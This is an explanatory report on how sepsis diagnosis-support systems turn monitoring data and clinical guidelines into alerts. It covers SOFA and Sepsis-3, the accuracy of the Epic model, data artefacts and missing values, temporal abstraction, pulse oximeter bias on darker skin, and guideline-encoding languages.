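# Diagnosis suggestions from patient monitoring data and clinical guidelines: how they work, how they are assured and how clinicians rely on them

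## What these systems do and the terms needed to follow them

Clinical decision support is software that uses a patient's data to give a clinician advice about that patient. Beeler, Bates and Hug (2014), in *Clinical decision support systems*, describe it as a link between patient data and an electronic knowledge base, and their categories range from help with drug doses to full expert systems. Some of this software reads monitoring data, meaning repeated measurements of a patient, from continuous waveforms to vital signs charted every few hours. It produces a diagnosis suggestion, which names a condition the patient may have or may soon develop, for a clinician to accept or reject. Much of the evidence concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

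*Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) describes the sepsis alert at Ochsner Health, a hospital group centred on Louisiana. The alert uses a risk score from Epic Systems, an American vendor of electronic health records. When a doctor enters an order or a note for a ward patient with a high score, a panel appears, orange for high risk and red for very high. It shows vital signs and laboratory results, with a prompt to start the hospital's sepsis protocol and a timer. The doctor can decline by choosing one of four replies: the patient does not clinically have sepsis, treatment is already adequate, the patient is on comfort measures, or the doctor is only reviewing the chart. The first reply silences the alert for 24 hours.

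Nurses get a different panel, where they answer three questions in order: whether the symptoms suggest infection, whether at least two listed signs are present, and whether any organ is failing for a reason other than chronic illness. The panel displays the relevant chart data and highlights abnormal values. If all three answers are yes, the nurse can order a lactate test (lactate in the blood tends to rise in severe illness), take vital signs more often and start the timer. Over six months in 2022, 237 screenings had three yes answers. Staff started the treatment protocol for 39 of those patients and recorded that another 182 were already receiving appropriate care.

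### From measurement to decision

There are six steps from measurement to decision. First, a sensor or a nurse measures something, such as blood pressure. Software then cleans the data by discarding errors such as a reading from a loose cuff, converting units, and filling gaps by a fixed rule. In the third step, called temporal abstraction, the software turns time-stamped measurements into statements about an interval, such as "blood pressure falling for two hours". It then compares these statements, or the numbers themselves, with a clinical guideline or a model fitted to past patients. If the result passes a set level, a display brings it to someone's attention. Finally, a clinician decides what to do.

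Errors can enter at any of these points, and early ones can carry through to later steps. A false reading that data cleaning misses can produce a false trend and then a false alert. A correct suggestion may make no difference if the nurse who receives it has already called the doctor. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's suggestions without enough checking, can lead to harm when a suggestion is wrong.

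### Three kinds of input

A waveform is a signal that a monitor samples many times a second, such as the electrical trace of the heart. Even in intensive care, only some measurements are shown as waveforms. *Enhancing the Usability of Patient Monitoring Devices in Intensive Care Units* lists the heart trace, blood oxygen saturation, blood pressure from a line inside an artery, respiration and exhaled carbon dioxide as both waveforms and numbers. Blood pressure from an arm cuff and temperature appear only as numbers.

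Charted vital signs are much sparser. Staff on general medical wards typically take them every four to eight hours, according to *Impact on Patient Outcomes of Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring on Medical Wards*, and an abnormality can go unnoticed between rounds.

Laboratory and record data include blood tests, cultures, X-ray reports, age, and drug orders. They arrive when a clinician asks for them, so their presence gives information about what the clinician suspects. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* describes a score that rose by an unknown amount after a doctor ordered antibiotics. A high score after that order partly reflects the doctor's diagnosis.

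Vendors and hospitals often describe a system as continuous when it recalculates often but receives new measurements infrequently. The current version of the Epic Sepsis Model, studied in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), produces a new score every 15 minutes. On a ward where a nurse takes blood pressure every four to eight hours, 16 to 32 consecutive scores use the same blood pressure reading. Wearable sensors only partly solve this problem. The chest patch in *Impact of wearable wireless continuous vital sign monitoring in abdominal surgical patients* records heart and breathing rates continuously and sends them every five minutes. The software uses them to update a warning score every hour, but the patch does not measure blood pressure or oxygen.

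The kind of input also affects how the law treats a system. United States law exempts some decision support from medical-device regulation, but not software that analyses a signal or pattern from a monitoring device. NHS England warns hospitals in its implementation guide that some decision support systems also count as medical devices in England.

### Sepsis, Sepsis-3 and the SOFA score

No laboratory test or scan settles whether a patient has sepsis, so a task force of 19 specialists wrote a definition and measurable criteria. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defines sepsis as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". A patient meets the criteria if they have a suspected or documented infection and an acute rise of at least two points in their Sequential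 Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score.

SOFA grades six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4, for a total between 0 and 24. The original version runs as follows.

| Organ system and measure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs: oxygen pressure in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen breathed in (mm Hg) | ≥400 | <400 | <300 | <200 with breathing support | <100 with breathing support |
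| Clotting: platelets (thousands per µL) | ≥150 | <150 | <100 | <50 | <20 |
| Liver: bilirubin (mg/dL) | <1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | >12.0 |
| Circulation: mean arterial pressure, or drugs that support it (µg/kg/min) | ≥70 mm Hg | <70 mm Hg | dopamine <5, or any dobutamine | dopamine 5.1–15, or epinephrine or norepinephrine ≤0.1 | dopamine >15, or epinephrine or norepinephrine >0.1 |
| Brain: Glasgow Coma Scale, from 3 to 15 (fully alert) | 15 | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | <6 |
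| Kidneys: creatinine (mg/dL) or urine output | <1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9, or <500 mL/day | >5.0, or <200 mL/day |

Singer and colleagues would give a patient with pneumonia and no earlier organ disease a baseline SOFA score of zero. Platelets of 140 add one point and a creatinine of 1.4 adds another, so the patient has sepsis. Neither result looks dramatic, but in a general hospital population with suspected infection, about 10% of patients with a score of 2 or more died. Septic shock is a more severe subset of sepsis in which the patient, despite adequate fluids, needs drugs to keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mm Hg or above and has a lactate level over 2 mmol/L. More than 40% of these patients die in hospital.

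The task force also proposed a shorter bedside score, quick SOFA (qSOFA), which needs no blood test. It gives one point each for a breathing rate of at least 22 a minute, altered mental state, and systolic blood pressure of 100 mm Hg or less. Two points should prompt a clinician to look for organ dysfunction.

Both halves of the Sepsis-3 criteria, suspected infection and the SOFA score, depend on what staff chose to do. Cultures come back positive in only 30% to 40% of cases, so researchers usually infer suspected infection from a record that a clinician took a culture and gave antibiotics within a set interval. Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues (2023), in *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*, point out that the score's designers meant it to describe organ function, not to predict outcome, and that their rule treats a missing value as normal. Bilirubin, which is used to score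 the liver, is the value most often missing, and a patient with a failing liver scores zero for that organ if nobody tests it.

In October 2025 an international group released a revised score, SOFA-2. A fingertip oxygen reading can now replace an arterial sample, drug treatment for delirium scores at least one point, and a missing value counts as normal on the first day and is filled with the last known value after that (Ryoo, 2025, *Updated Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 score*). These changes affect who is labelled septic. Zhu, Li and colleagues applied both versions to 74,615 intensive-care patients with suspected infection (2026, *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*). The versions agreed for 89.62% of patients. SOFA-2 alone labelled 6.84% as septic and the original alone 3.54%, and both of these groups died more often than patients whom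 neither version labelled septic. There are no new sepsis criteria based on SOFA-2 yet, and Lobo, Roepke and colleagues advise calculating both scores during the transition (2025, *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*).

Sepsis-3 defines who has sepsis. Treatment guidelines give advice on managing it. One example is the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), which contain 129 statements, 46 of them new.

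### Rules and learned models

A rule-based system applies a guideline's criteria directly to the patient's data. A typical sepsis rule comes from the 1991 definition, which required infection plus at least two of four signs of systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS): a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C, a heart rate above 90, fast breathing (or low carbon dioxide in the blood), and an abnormal white cell count. A patient with a temperature of 38.4°C and a pulse of 104 has two of these signs, so the system issues an alert, and anyone can trace why. NHS England gives the example of Cambridge University Hospitals, which issues an electronic alert when a patient's charted observations meet sepsis criteria, then guides staff through the tests. Salford Royal, another English hospital trust, prompts staff to assess newly admitted or confused patients for delirium. Longer guidelines need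 to be written in a formal language that software can run, and a guideline in this form is called a computer-interpretable guideline.

Early warning scores are also rules. They add up weighted points for breathing, pulse, blood pressure and other vital signs, as *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* explains. They flag that a patient is getting worse but do not name a condition, so they do not count as diagnosis suggestions.

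Learned models use the definition of the disease to label their training data. In *Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit*, an early example from 2016, the researchers searched old records for a culture order together with a dose of antibiotics and took the earlier of the two as the moment of suspicion. They opened a window from 48 hours before that moment to 24 hours after it, and compared each hour's SOFA score with the score at the start of the window. They marked the first hour with a rise of two points as the onset of sepsis and gave the patient the label 1. They gave all other patients the label 0. A learning algorithm then looked for patterns in the data that separated the two groups.

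Once in use, such a model measures how closely a patient resembles earlier patients who later met Sepsis-3, rather than checking whether the patient meets it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current Epic model combines 66 features through a large set of small decision trees and returns a score from 0 to 100. A score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis.

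The labels used to train a model matter as much as its algorithm. If no clinician suspected infection and took cultures, a patient with sepsis was labelled as not having it, and the model learned from that mistake. Studies may also use the same name for different labels. Wong and colleagues required a two-point rise in SOFA and at least two doses of antibiotics. Tuttle and colleagues also report using Sepsis-3, but they counted a two-point rise in qSOFA, which Singer and colleagues had offered only as a bedside prompt. The accuracy figures from the two studies therefore apply to somewhat different targets. When a definition changes, a hospital can edit a rule, but a learned model needs new labels and retraining.

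Many hospitals combine learned models with written rules. At Ochsner, a learned model selects the patient, and the nurse then asks three questions that work much like a written rule.

### How the field got here

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, held several hundred if-then rules about severe bacterial infections. A doctor typed answers to its questions, and the program listed the likely organisms, with a degree of certainty for each, and recommended antibiotics. It never entered routine care. Doctors had to type in the findings by hand because hospitals had few electronic records that a program could read. Simpler software had more success, such as the programs pharmacists used from the 1960s to check prescriptions for allergies and interactions. As hospitals moved orders and results into electronic records, similar rules could run automatically,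 including sepsis alerts based on SIRS.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that learned models are now replacing those rules. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018 and a replacement in 2022. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* describes the first as a regression that weighs demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data. Wong and colleagues report that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

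### Measures of accuracy

Five terms recur in every study of these systems. The examples below come from Tuttle and colleagues, who ran the current Epic model without alerting staff during 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of those stays.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | The score above which the system notifies a clinician | The researchers counted scores of 25 or more as alerts |
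| Sensitivity | The share of patients with the condition whom the system flags | It flagged 62% of stays with sepsis |
| Specificity | The share of patients without the condition whom the system does not flag | It left 87.6% of stays without sepsis unflagged |
| Positive predictive value | The share of flags that are correct | 14.5% of flags were correct, or about six false alerts for each true one |
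| AUROC | The probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it | 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect |

The same model had an AUROC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5% in the same patients. This is possible because sepsis occurred in only 3.3% of stays, so even a modest error rate among the rest produced far more false flags than true ones. The figures were calculated using only the highest relevant score from each stay, a method that Tuttle and colleagues argue inflates the result.

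AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, while sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value describe performance at the one a hospital chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also produces more false alerts, as does using looser criteria. In *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score*, the SIRS rule flagged 91.84% of the patients with suspected infection who died within 28 days, but its specificity was 41.33%, so it also flagged more than half of the survivors.

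A threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another. Wong and colleagues looked for the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of four American health systems, all of which had tuned the Epic model to their own past patients. That score was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At those thresholds, a patient with a score of 20 would have triggered an alert in Michigan but not in Atlanta.

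## From monitor signals to clinical findings

Bedside devices turn physical signals into numbers before any software calculates a sepsis score, and they lose some information in the process. A pulse oximeter, for example, clips onto the finger and estimates oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger and measures how much comes out the other side.

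The device first samples the light, which means measuring it many times a second. The sampling rate has to suit the signal. Hospital monitors usually sample the heart's electrical trace at least 250 times a second, because slower sampling would blur its narrow spikes. Filters then remove frequencies that cannot come from the heartbeat, such as hum from mains electricity and slow drift as the patient breathes. A filter strong enough to hold the heart trace steady can also distort the ST segment, the part that doctors inspect for signs of a heart attack.

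Next, the oximeter separates the pulsing part of the light signal, which comes from arterial blood, from the steady part, which comes mostly from skin, bone and veins. It then calculates a ratio:

R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) ÷ (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

Manufacturers measure R in healthy volunteers who breathe low-oxygen gas and fit a curve that converts R into a saturation. A common textbook approximation is 110 − 25R, so an R of 0.6 gives 95%. The device averages its results over several seconds to keep the display steady, which delays its response to a sudden drop.

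The hospital record keeps far fewer values than the monitor displays. Suppose a patient's oxygen saturation is 96% for 13 minutes and then 82% for two. The average over those 15 minutes is 94%, the median is 96%, and a nurse who copies the display at the end will write down 82%. All three methods are reasonable, but a model built on values from one may behave differently when a hospital uses another.

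### Artefacts and signal quality

An artefact is a change in a signal that does not come from the process the device is meant to measure. Simple checks reject impossible values, such as a heart rate of 400, and jumps too large for the time between two readings. Other checks compare signals. If the heart trace gives a pulse rate of 80 and the oximeter gives 140, at least one is probably wrong. Software can also compare each pulse wave with the patient's recent average wave and use the share of waves that match as a signal-quality score. A loose cut-off for that score lets noise through, but a strict one discards good data from patients with weak or irregular pulses, who are often the sickest.

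Movement can cause wrong readings or none at all. *Agreement of consumer wearable pulse oximeters across activity conditions and skin pigmentation* (2026) compared four consumer devices with two clinical oximeters while people sat, walked on a treadmill and recovered. A device from Wellue read too low during walking, and its error shrank afterwards. The Garmin and Apple watches often gave no reading on the treadmill. Hospital monitors use different sensors, so the size of these effects may differ on a ward.

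A monitor can usually detect that a pulse oximeter probe has fallen off completely, because the signal goes flat or erratic. A partly dislodged probe is harder to detect because stray light can still produce a believable reading. Blood pressure readings from a line inside an artery can also be wrong but believable. If the pressure sensor slips 10 cm below the level of the heart, every reading rises by about 7 mm Hg, but the waveform still looks normal. Signal-quality scores can miss a constant error like this because they detect noise.

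The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses some of these faults in a draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). It recommends that manufacturers test all continuous oximeters during motion. It also recommends that the device indicate when its signal is inadequate and when a reading is out of date because more than 30 seconds have passed between updates. These warnings help a nurse at the bedside, but they help decision support only if the hospital's systems pass them on with the reading, and many records store only the number.

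### Wrong times and wrong patients

Monitors, laboratory analysers and record systems each have their own clock. A monitor that gains two seconds a day is a minute fast after a month. Charting delays are often longer. Suppose a nurse measures a low blood pressure at 08:00, a doctor gives fluids at 08:30, and the nurse enters the reading at 09:15. If the record stores only the time of entry, the low reading appears to come after the fluids, and software may classify the treatment as ineffective.

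A laboratory result has several timestamps: when staff drew the blood, when the analyser finished, and when the result reached the record. A lactate sample drawn at 14:00 might produce a result at 15:10. If researchers file it under 14:00, a model tested on old records can use the result at 14:05, over an hour before any clinician could have seen it. The model will then seem to give earlier warning than it can on a ward.

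Software that combines readings from different devices must also decide how close in time two values have to be to count as a pair. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (2023) used the records of patients with COVID-19 and paired each arterial blood result with an oximeter reading taken within 10 minutes of it. A patient's oxygen level can change a good deal in that time. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), staff read the oximeter immediately before drawing the blood, which removes most of this mismatch.

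Readings can also enter the wrong patient's record. A monitor often identifies a bed, and a separate system links the bed to a person. If staff move a patient and nobody updates the link, the next occupant's readings enter the previous occupant's record. Range checks rarely catch this because the readings are real and plausible. Scanning the patient's wristband when connecting the monitor prevents many of these errors, and software can check for sudden changes in things that should be stable, such as weight or a long-standing heart rhythm. The FDA recommends checking that readings pass uncorrupted from an oximeter to the monitor that displays them, but that check doesn't show whether they enter the right patient's record.

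### Values that nobody measured

Many values are missing from a patient's record because nobody saw a reason to measure them. Whether a lactate test was ordered, for example, is a clue to how worried the doctor was. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything else in the record. Lactate can fit this description because a doctor may decide whether to order the test from how ill the patient looks, which the record does not capture.

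Most models need a number in every field, so developers fill in missing values, a step called imputation. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a lactate test, with an average result of 2.8 mmol/L, and the other 800 would have averaged 1.2 if tested. Filling the gaps with the measured average records a raised lactate for 800 mostly healthy people. Filling them with a normal value works better for most of these patients, but hides the few who were seriously ill. The original SOFA score has this weakness with bilirubin, as described above.

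Carrying the last value forward causes a different error. If a nurse records a blood pressure of 118 at 06:00 and takes the next reading at 14:00, the filled-in data show eight hours of steady pressure. A model cannot distinguish this from eight hours of repeated measurements unless it also receives the age of each value. More elaborate methods estimate a missing value from the patient's other data, often several times to reflect the uncertainty. They usually assume that patients with the same recorded data are alike whether or not the value was measured. That assumption fails when a doctor orders a measurement because of a worry they did not record.

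Developers can instead give the model an input that records whether anyone ordered the test. This often improves accuracy, but it makes the model depend on local testing habits. If a hospital starts testing lactate in everyone on admission, an order no longer indicates that a clinician was concerned. An alert that prompts a nurse to order lactate, as the one at Ochsner does, could raise the patient's next score just because the test was ordered.

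An oximeter can also look more accurate than it is if it goes blank whenever the signal is difficult and researchers count only the readings it displayed. The FDA therefore recommends that manufacturers keep invalid and missing pairs in the analysis and report how many there were.

### How points become states, trends and patterns

Guidelines often depend on what has happened over a period of time, such as whether blood pressure has been falling or a fever has lasted two days. Yuval Shahar developed much of the theory for identifying such patterns at Stanford University in the 1990s. *A framework for knowledge-based temporal abstraction* (1997) divides the work into five mechanisms that are the same in every field of medicine. Experts supply the medical knowledge separately: which measurements exist and how they relate, how to classify their values, which statements remain true when intervals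 are joined or divided, and how measurements behave over time. Shahar built the method into a program called RÉSUMÉ and evaluated it on treatment protocols, children's growth, diabetes and road traffic.

The first mechanism establishes the context, since the same number can mean different things. A systolic pressure of 110 is ordinary in a healthy adult. In a patient receiving norepinephrine to raise it, 110 shows that the drug is working, and in someone whose pressure is usually 170, it may be dangerously low. An event such as the start of a drug infusion opens a context, which can outlast the event and can change both how the program classifies a value and how long it treats that value as valid.

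The second mechanism, point abstraction, puts one or more values from the same moment into a class, such as "low". Temporal inference, the third, draws conclusions about intervals that overlap or meet. Two adjoining hours of low blood pressure make two hours of low blood pressure, but two successive pregnancies do not make one long pregnancy, so the program needs information about which statements it may join. Temporal interpolation, the fourth, joins intervals separated by a gap. The fifth mechanism searches for patterns among the results.

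The following series shows how this works, using illustrative settings. A systolic pressure of 100 mm Hg or less counts as low, and a change of at least 5 mm Hg between accepted readings counts as a rise or fall.

| Time | Systolic pressure (mm Hg) | Artefact check | Change since last accepted reading | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 128 | accepted | none | not low |
| 10:30 | 121 | accepted | −7 | not low |
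| 11:00 | 115 | accepted | −6 | not low |
| 11:30 | 171 (loose cuff) | rejected | none | none |
| 12:00 | 104 | accepted | −11 | not low |

The program labels both 10:00 to 10:30 and 10:30 to 11:00 as falling, and joins the two intervals because they meet. The rejected reading leaves an hour's gap before noon. Whether the program bridges it depends on how long a reading remains believable. Shahar uses persistence functions, which extend belief in a value forwards and backwards from the moment of measurement. If belief fades exponentially at a rate λ and must stay above a threshold θ, each reading holds for ln(1/θ)/λ in either direction, and the longest gap the program can bridge is twice that.

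If belief halves every hour and the threshold is 0.7, each reading holds for about 31 minutes. The 11:00 reading therefore extends forward to 11:31 and the noon reading back to 11:29. Because these periods overlap, the program reports that systolic pressure has been falling for two hours, by 24 mm Hg in total. The patient's pressure has not yet been classed as low at any point, so a rule that checked only for low pressure would have missed the fall.

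Small changes to the data or settings alter this result. If the reading of 171 had passed the artefact check, the series would have contained a fall, a sharp rise and another fall, with no fall lasting two hours. On a ward with readings every four hours, these settings would never produce a trend. Allowing readings to persist for longer would fix that, but the program would then report a steady four-hour fall from only two measurements. *Abstraction of Time-Oriented Clinical Data* (Combi, Keravnou and Shahar) notes that persistence rules can produce an interval from even a single measurement.

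When the program extends values backwards, it also revises its earlier conclusions. At 11:45 it could conclude only that pressure had been falling until 11:00. At noon it filled in the hour since 11:00. Anyone investigating a missed alert needs a log of what the program concluded at the time, because rerunning it on the complete data gives a different answer.

Patterns combine several intervals, for example "pressure falling for two hours while breathing is fast and temperature has been high for at least an hour". They can also reduce false alarms. A rule for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, might require two separate one-minute episodes within ten minutes before triggering an alert. Clinicians may want to see the basis for such a conclusion, and Shahar and Cheng describe a display for moving between the intervals and the raw data in *Ontology-Driven Visualization of Temporal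 Abstractions*. A nurse could use it to go from "falling for two hours" to the original pressure readings.

### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

A pulse oximeter that reads slightly too high on darker skin will pass every check described so far, because its readings are plausible and agree with one another. Experiments on live pigs, reported in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, suggest a cause. Pigment made red-light absorption change less when oxygen saturation changed, so the oximeter's output also changed less than it should have.

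Hospital records have long suggested that the accuracy of pulse oximeters varies with ethnicity. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* (2024), a systematic review, covers 18 retrospective clinical studies, 17 of which found some inaccuracy related to ethnicity. The COVID-19 study of 24,504 patients with paired oximeter and arterial readings counted cases of occult hypoxaemia, in which arterial saturation was below 88% while the oximeter showed 92% to 96%. It occurred in 18.3% of Black patients, 20.9% of Hispanic patients and 13.0% of White patients. In *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021) found that low oxygen that the oximeter missed was associated with organ dysfunction and death. Such studies use race as a stand-in for skin tone and include only patients whose doctors ordered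 an arterial sample, so they cannot show exactly how large the effect of pigment is.

The EquiOx study, one of two recent studies that measured skin colour with an instrument, compared 1,760 pairs of readings from 631 intensive-care patients in San Francisco. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025), the oximeters usually read too low, by a median of 1.7 percentage points. After adjustment, readings were 0.5 points higher on dark skin than on light skin, so they were closer to the true value on average. But 20% of all readings were too high and could therefore hide low oxygen, and these were more common in patients with dark skin.

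Martin and colleagues found a similar pattern in 903 patients in 24 English intensive-care units, using five fingertip oximeters supplied by the NHS for home use. At the same arterial saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. This small difference led to many more missed cases of low saturation. When arterial saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeters showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of readings on dark skin, depending on the model, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% on light skin. About nine in ten of the low arterial values were between 88% and 92%, close enough to the threshold for a one-point shift to matter. The researchers did not test hospital monitors, so these miss rates apply only to the five home models.

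The standard measure of oximeter accuracy barely registers such a shift. It is the root mean square error, which combines constant error and random scatter:

error = √(bias² + scatter²)

An oximeter with a scatter of 2.5 points and no bias has an error of 2.5. Adding a bias of 1.5 points raises the error to 2.9, which still meets the limit of 3 in the FDA's draft. In EquiOx the error was 3.9. Carolyn Hendrickson, the study's first author, says in the American College of Cardiology's *EquiOx* (2025) that oximeters are much less certain in critically ill patients than in the healthy volunteers on whom manufacturers test them. Weak blood flow to the fingers may be part of the reason. *Identifying performance differences between two pulse oximetry systems* describes a study in which volunteers with dark skin and weak blood flow had occult hypoxaemia in 30.2% of readings from a Masimo device and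 7.9% from a Nellcor device. Septic shock often reduces blood flow to the fingers, so the error may be larger in some of the patients for whom a sepsis alert matters most.

The FDA's draft would set stricter requirements than the current international standard, which Martin and colleagues note needs only 10 participants and has no skin-tone requirements. The draft recommends at least 150 healthy volunteers, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups, and 3,000 or more paired readings. Average bias should differ between groups by less than 1.5 points at saturations above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points from 70% to 85%. Martin and colleagues consider the 1.5-point limit too generous because, in their study, differences of that size were associated with large differences in missed cases.

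The FDA published the draft in January 2025 and has not finalised it. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the final version is on the agency's second-tier list for the 2027 fiscal year, which covers documents it will publish if resources permit. The final version will be voluntary, as was the weaker recommendation on skin tone that the FDA made in 2013. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the clearance summaries since 2016 contain any term relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour.

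### How one error spreads

Suppose a patient's arterial saturation is 93% and the oximeter shows 95%. In NEWS2, an early warning score that English hospitals use, 93% adds two points and 95% adds one, so the patient's total is a point too low. A rule set to fire when saturation is below 94% does not fire. Martin and colleagues advise clinicians to give trends more weight than single readings, which helps if the error stays constant. But all five of their oximeters read too low at high saturations and too high at low ones, so a real fall looks smaller than it is and may be too small for temporal abstraction to classify as a trend.

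An oximeter's error depends on the oximeter model and the true saturation as well as on skin tone, so software cannot correct it by subtracting a fixed amount for patients with darker skin. Hospital records also seldom contain a measurement of skin tone, and a hospital that buys new oximeters may change the error without anyone noticing.

A doctor who sees a reassuring 95% has less reason to order an arterial sample, which would reveal the mistake. If the software then fills in the missing result with a normal value, the record contains two pieces of evidence that the patient's lungs are working well.

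The error can also enter a learned model through its training labels. Under SOFA-2, a patient whose fingertip oxygen reading is too high may score one point too low for the lungs and miss the two-point rise needed for a sepsis label. The training data would then record that patient as not having sepsis. If researchers test the model against labels made in the same way, they will count its failure to alert for such a patient as correct.

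## Writing a clinical guideline as rules a computer can run

A rule-based system compares findings such as "systolic pressure falling for two hours" with a clinical guideline. Guideline authors write for trained clinicians, who fill in much of the meaning. The encoder, who turns the text into rules, has to write down what clinicians would fill in.

NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, publishes guidelines for England and Wales. Its *Suspected sepsis in people aged 16 or over* (2025) describes a NEWS2 early warning score of 7 or more in two ways. NICE first tells clinicians to use their judgement when interpreting the score, and says only that 7 or more "suggests" high risk. Nine pages later, it states that a person with suspected or confirmed infection and a score of 7 or above is at high risk of severe illness or death from sepsis. A programmer will write a prompt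 for a clinician to decide if they work from the earlier passage, or a fixed rule if they work from the later one.

### Why a written guideline cannot run as it stands

Some terms have no definition that software could apply. NICE defines "suspected sepsis" but not "suspected infection", on which the rule depends. "Recently pregnant" means within four weeks of giving birth or 24 hours of a miscarriage or termination, but NICE adds that the period after a miscarriage or termination needs clinical judgement. A patient is "not responding" to fluids if heart rate, blood pressure, lactate or other signs fail to improve, but NICE does not specify how much change counts as improvement.

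An encoder who translated only the sentence about a score of 7 would miss exceptions found elsewhere in the document. Pregnant patients and those under 16 have their own guidelines. Someone who becomes unwell within 30 days of cancer drug treatment may have neutropenic sepsis, a form linked to a low white cell count, which also has its own guideline. Mottled skin or a rash that does not fade under pressure can justify a higher risk level than the score indicates. Under NICE's chapter on treatment, *Managing suspected sepsis*, a patient at moderate risk with a lactate above 2 mmol/L should receive the same care as one at high risk.

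The guideline sets precise time limits for treatment but no limit on how old a blood pressure reading may be when it enters the score. Patients at high risk should receive antibiotics within an hour of staff calculating the score, and fluids within an hour of staff identifying the high risk. For a patient who scores 7, both hours start at the same time. If a patient scores 5 and a doctor decides 40 minutes later that the risk is high, 20 minutes remain for the antibiotics and a full hour for the fluids.

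Other recommendations depend on a judgement that no field in the record contains, which software can only get by asking a clinician. For example, if a patient scores 5 or 6 and a single measurement contributes 3 of those points, a clinician must decide whether the infection or something else, such as a long-standing condition, caused the abnormal value. That decision determines whether antibiotics are due within one hour or can wait for up to three.

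*Adapting Clinical Guidelines for the Digital Age* (Michaels, 2023) describes a programme at the United States Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that traced many problems with decision support to the way authors had written the guideline. Authors may choose vague words when the research does not directly support a recommendation. NICE's committee found that the risk of death or intensive care rises at NEWS2 scores of 5 or more, but it took its four risk bands from a 2022 statement by the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges and from members' own experience. It has asked for research on how well the bands predict outcomes. The word "suggests" therefore fits the evidence, and writing a rule that reports high risk as a fact would overstate what the committee knew.

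Different people encoding a guideline also interpret the same vague phrase differently. Michaels counts more than 500 electronic health record vendors and over 6,000 hospitals in the United States, each of which may translate or adapt a guideline separately. She compares the result to the telephone game, in which a message changes as people pass it on.

### What the main languages can express

Since the late 1980s, computer scientists have designed formal languages for writing guidelines. These languages differ mainly in how much of a patient's care one piece of code can cover.

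| Language | Basic unit | What it expresses well | What it handles less easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden Syntax | A module that makes one decision | An event, a condition and a message | Care that unfolds over several days |
| GLIF | A flowchart of steps | Branches, parallel steps and patient states | Detailed limits on when each step may start or end |
| PROforma | A task: a plan, decision, action or enquiry | Arguments for and against an option, and requests for missing data | Overlapping plans with complex timing |
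| Asbru | A plan with time limits | Deadlines, goals, and conditions for stopping or resuming | Short, simple alerts |
| Clinical Quality Language with the FHIR guidelines specification | A query on record data, linked to a plan | Criteria based on codes, dates and values in the record | Weighing competing arguments, and tracking progress through a long plan |

An Arden Syntax module for the NICE rule would specify the event that starts it (a nurse saves new vital signs), the data it reads, the condition it tests and the message it sends. This format suits a single alert. Its best-known weakness is the data section, where each hospital writes its own database query between curly brackets. A hospital that receives a module from elsewhere has to rewrite the query, and a mistake there can make the rule fail even when its logic is correct.

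American universities jointly developed GLIF, the Guideline Interchange Format, in the 1990s. It represents a guideline as a flowchart, so an encoder can show that a score of 7 leads to blood tests and antibiotics in parallel, followed by a reassessment. PROforma, which John Fox and colleagues developed in London, can also weigh evidence. For a patient with a fever, the encoder could list a new cough as an argument for infection. Surgery the day before could be listed as an argument for another cause, because NICE warns that temperature can rise after surgery.

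Yuval Shahar, whose work on temporal abstraction is described above, helped create Asbru. Each plan can have a minimum and maximum duration, as well as earliest and latest start and finish times measured from a chosen event. An encoder could write that antibiotics must start within 60 minutes after the score, and fluids within 60 minutes after the finding of high risk, so that the two limits are timed separately.

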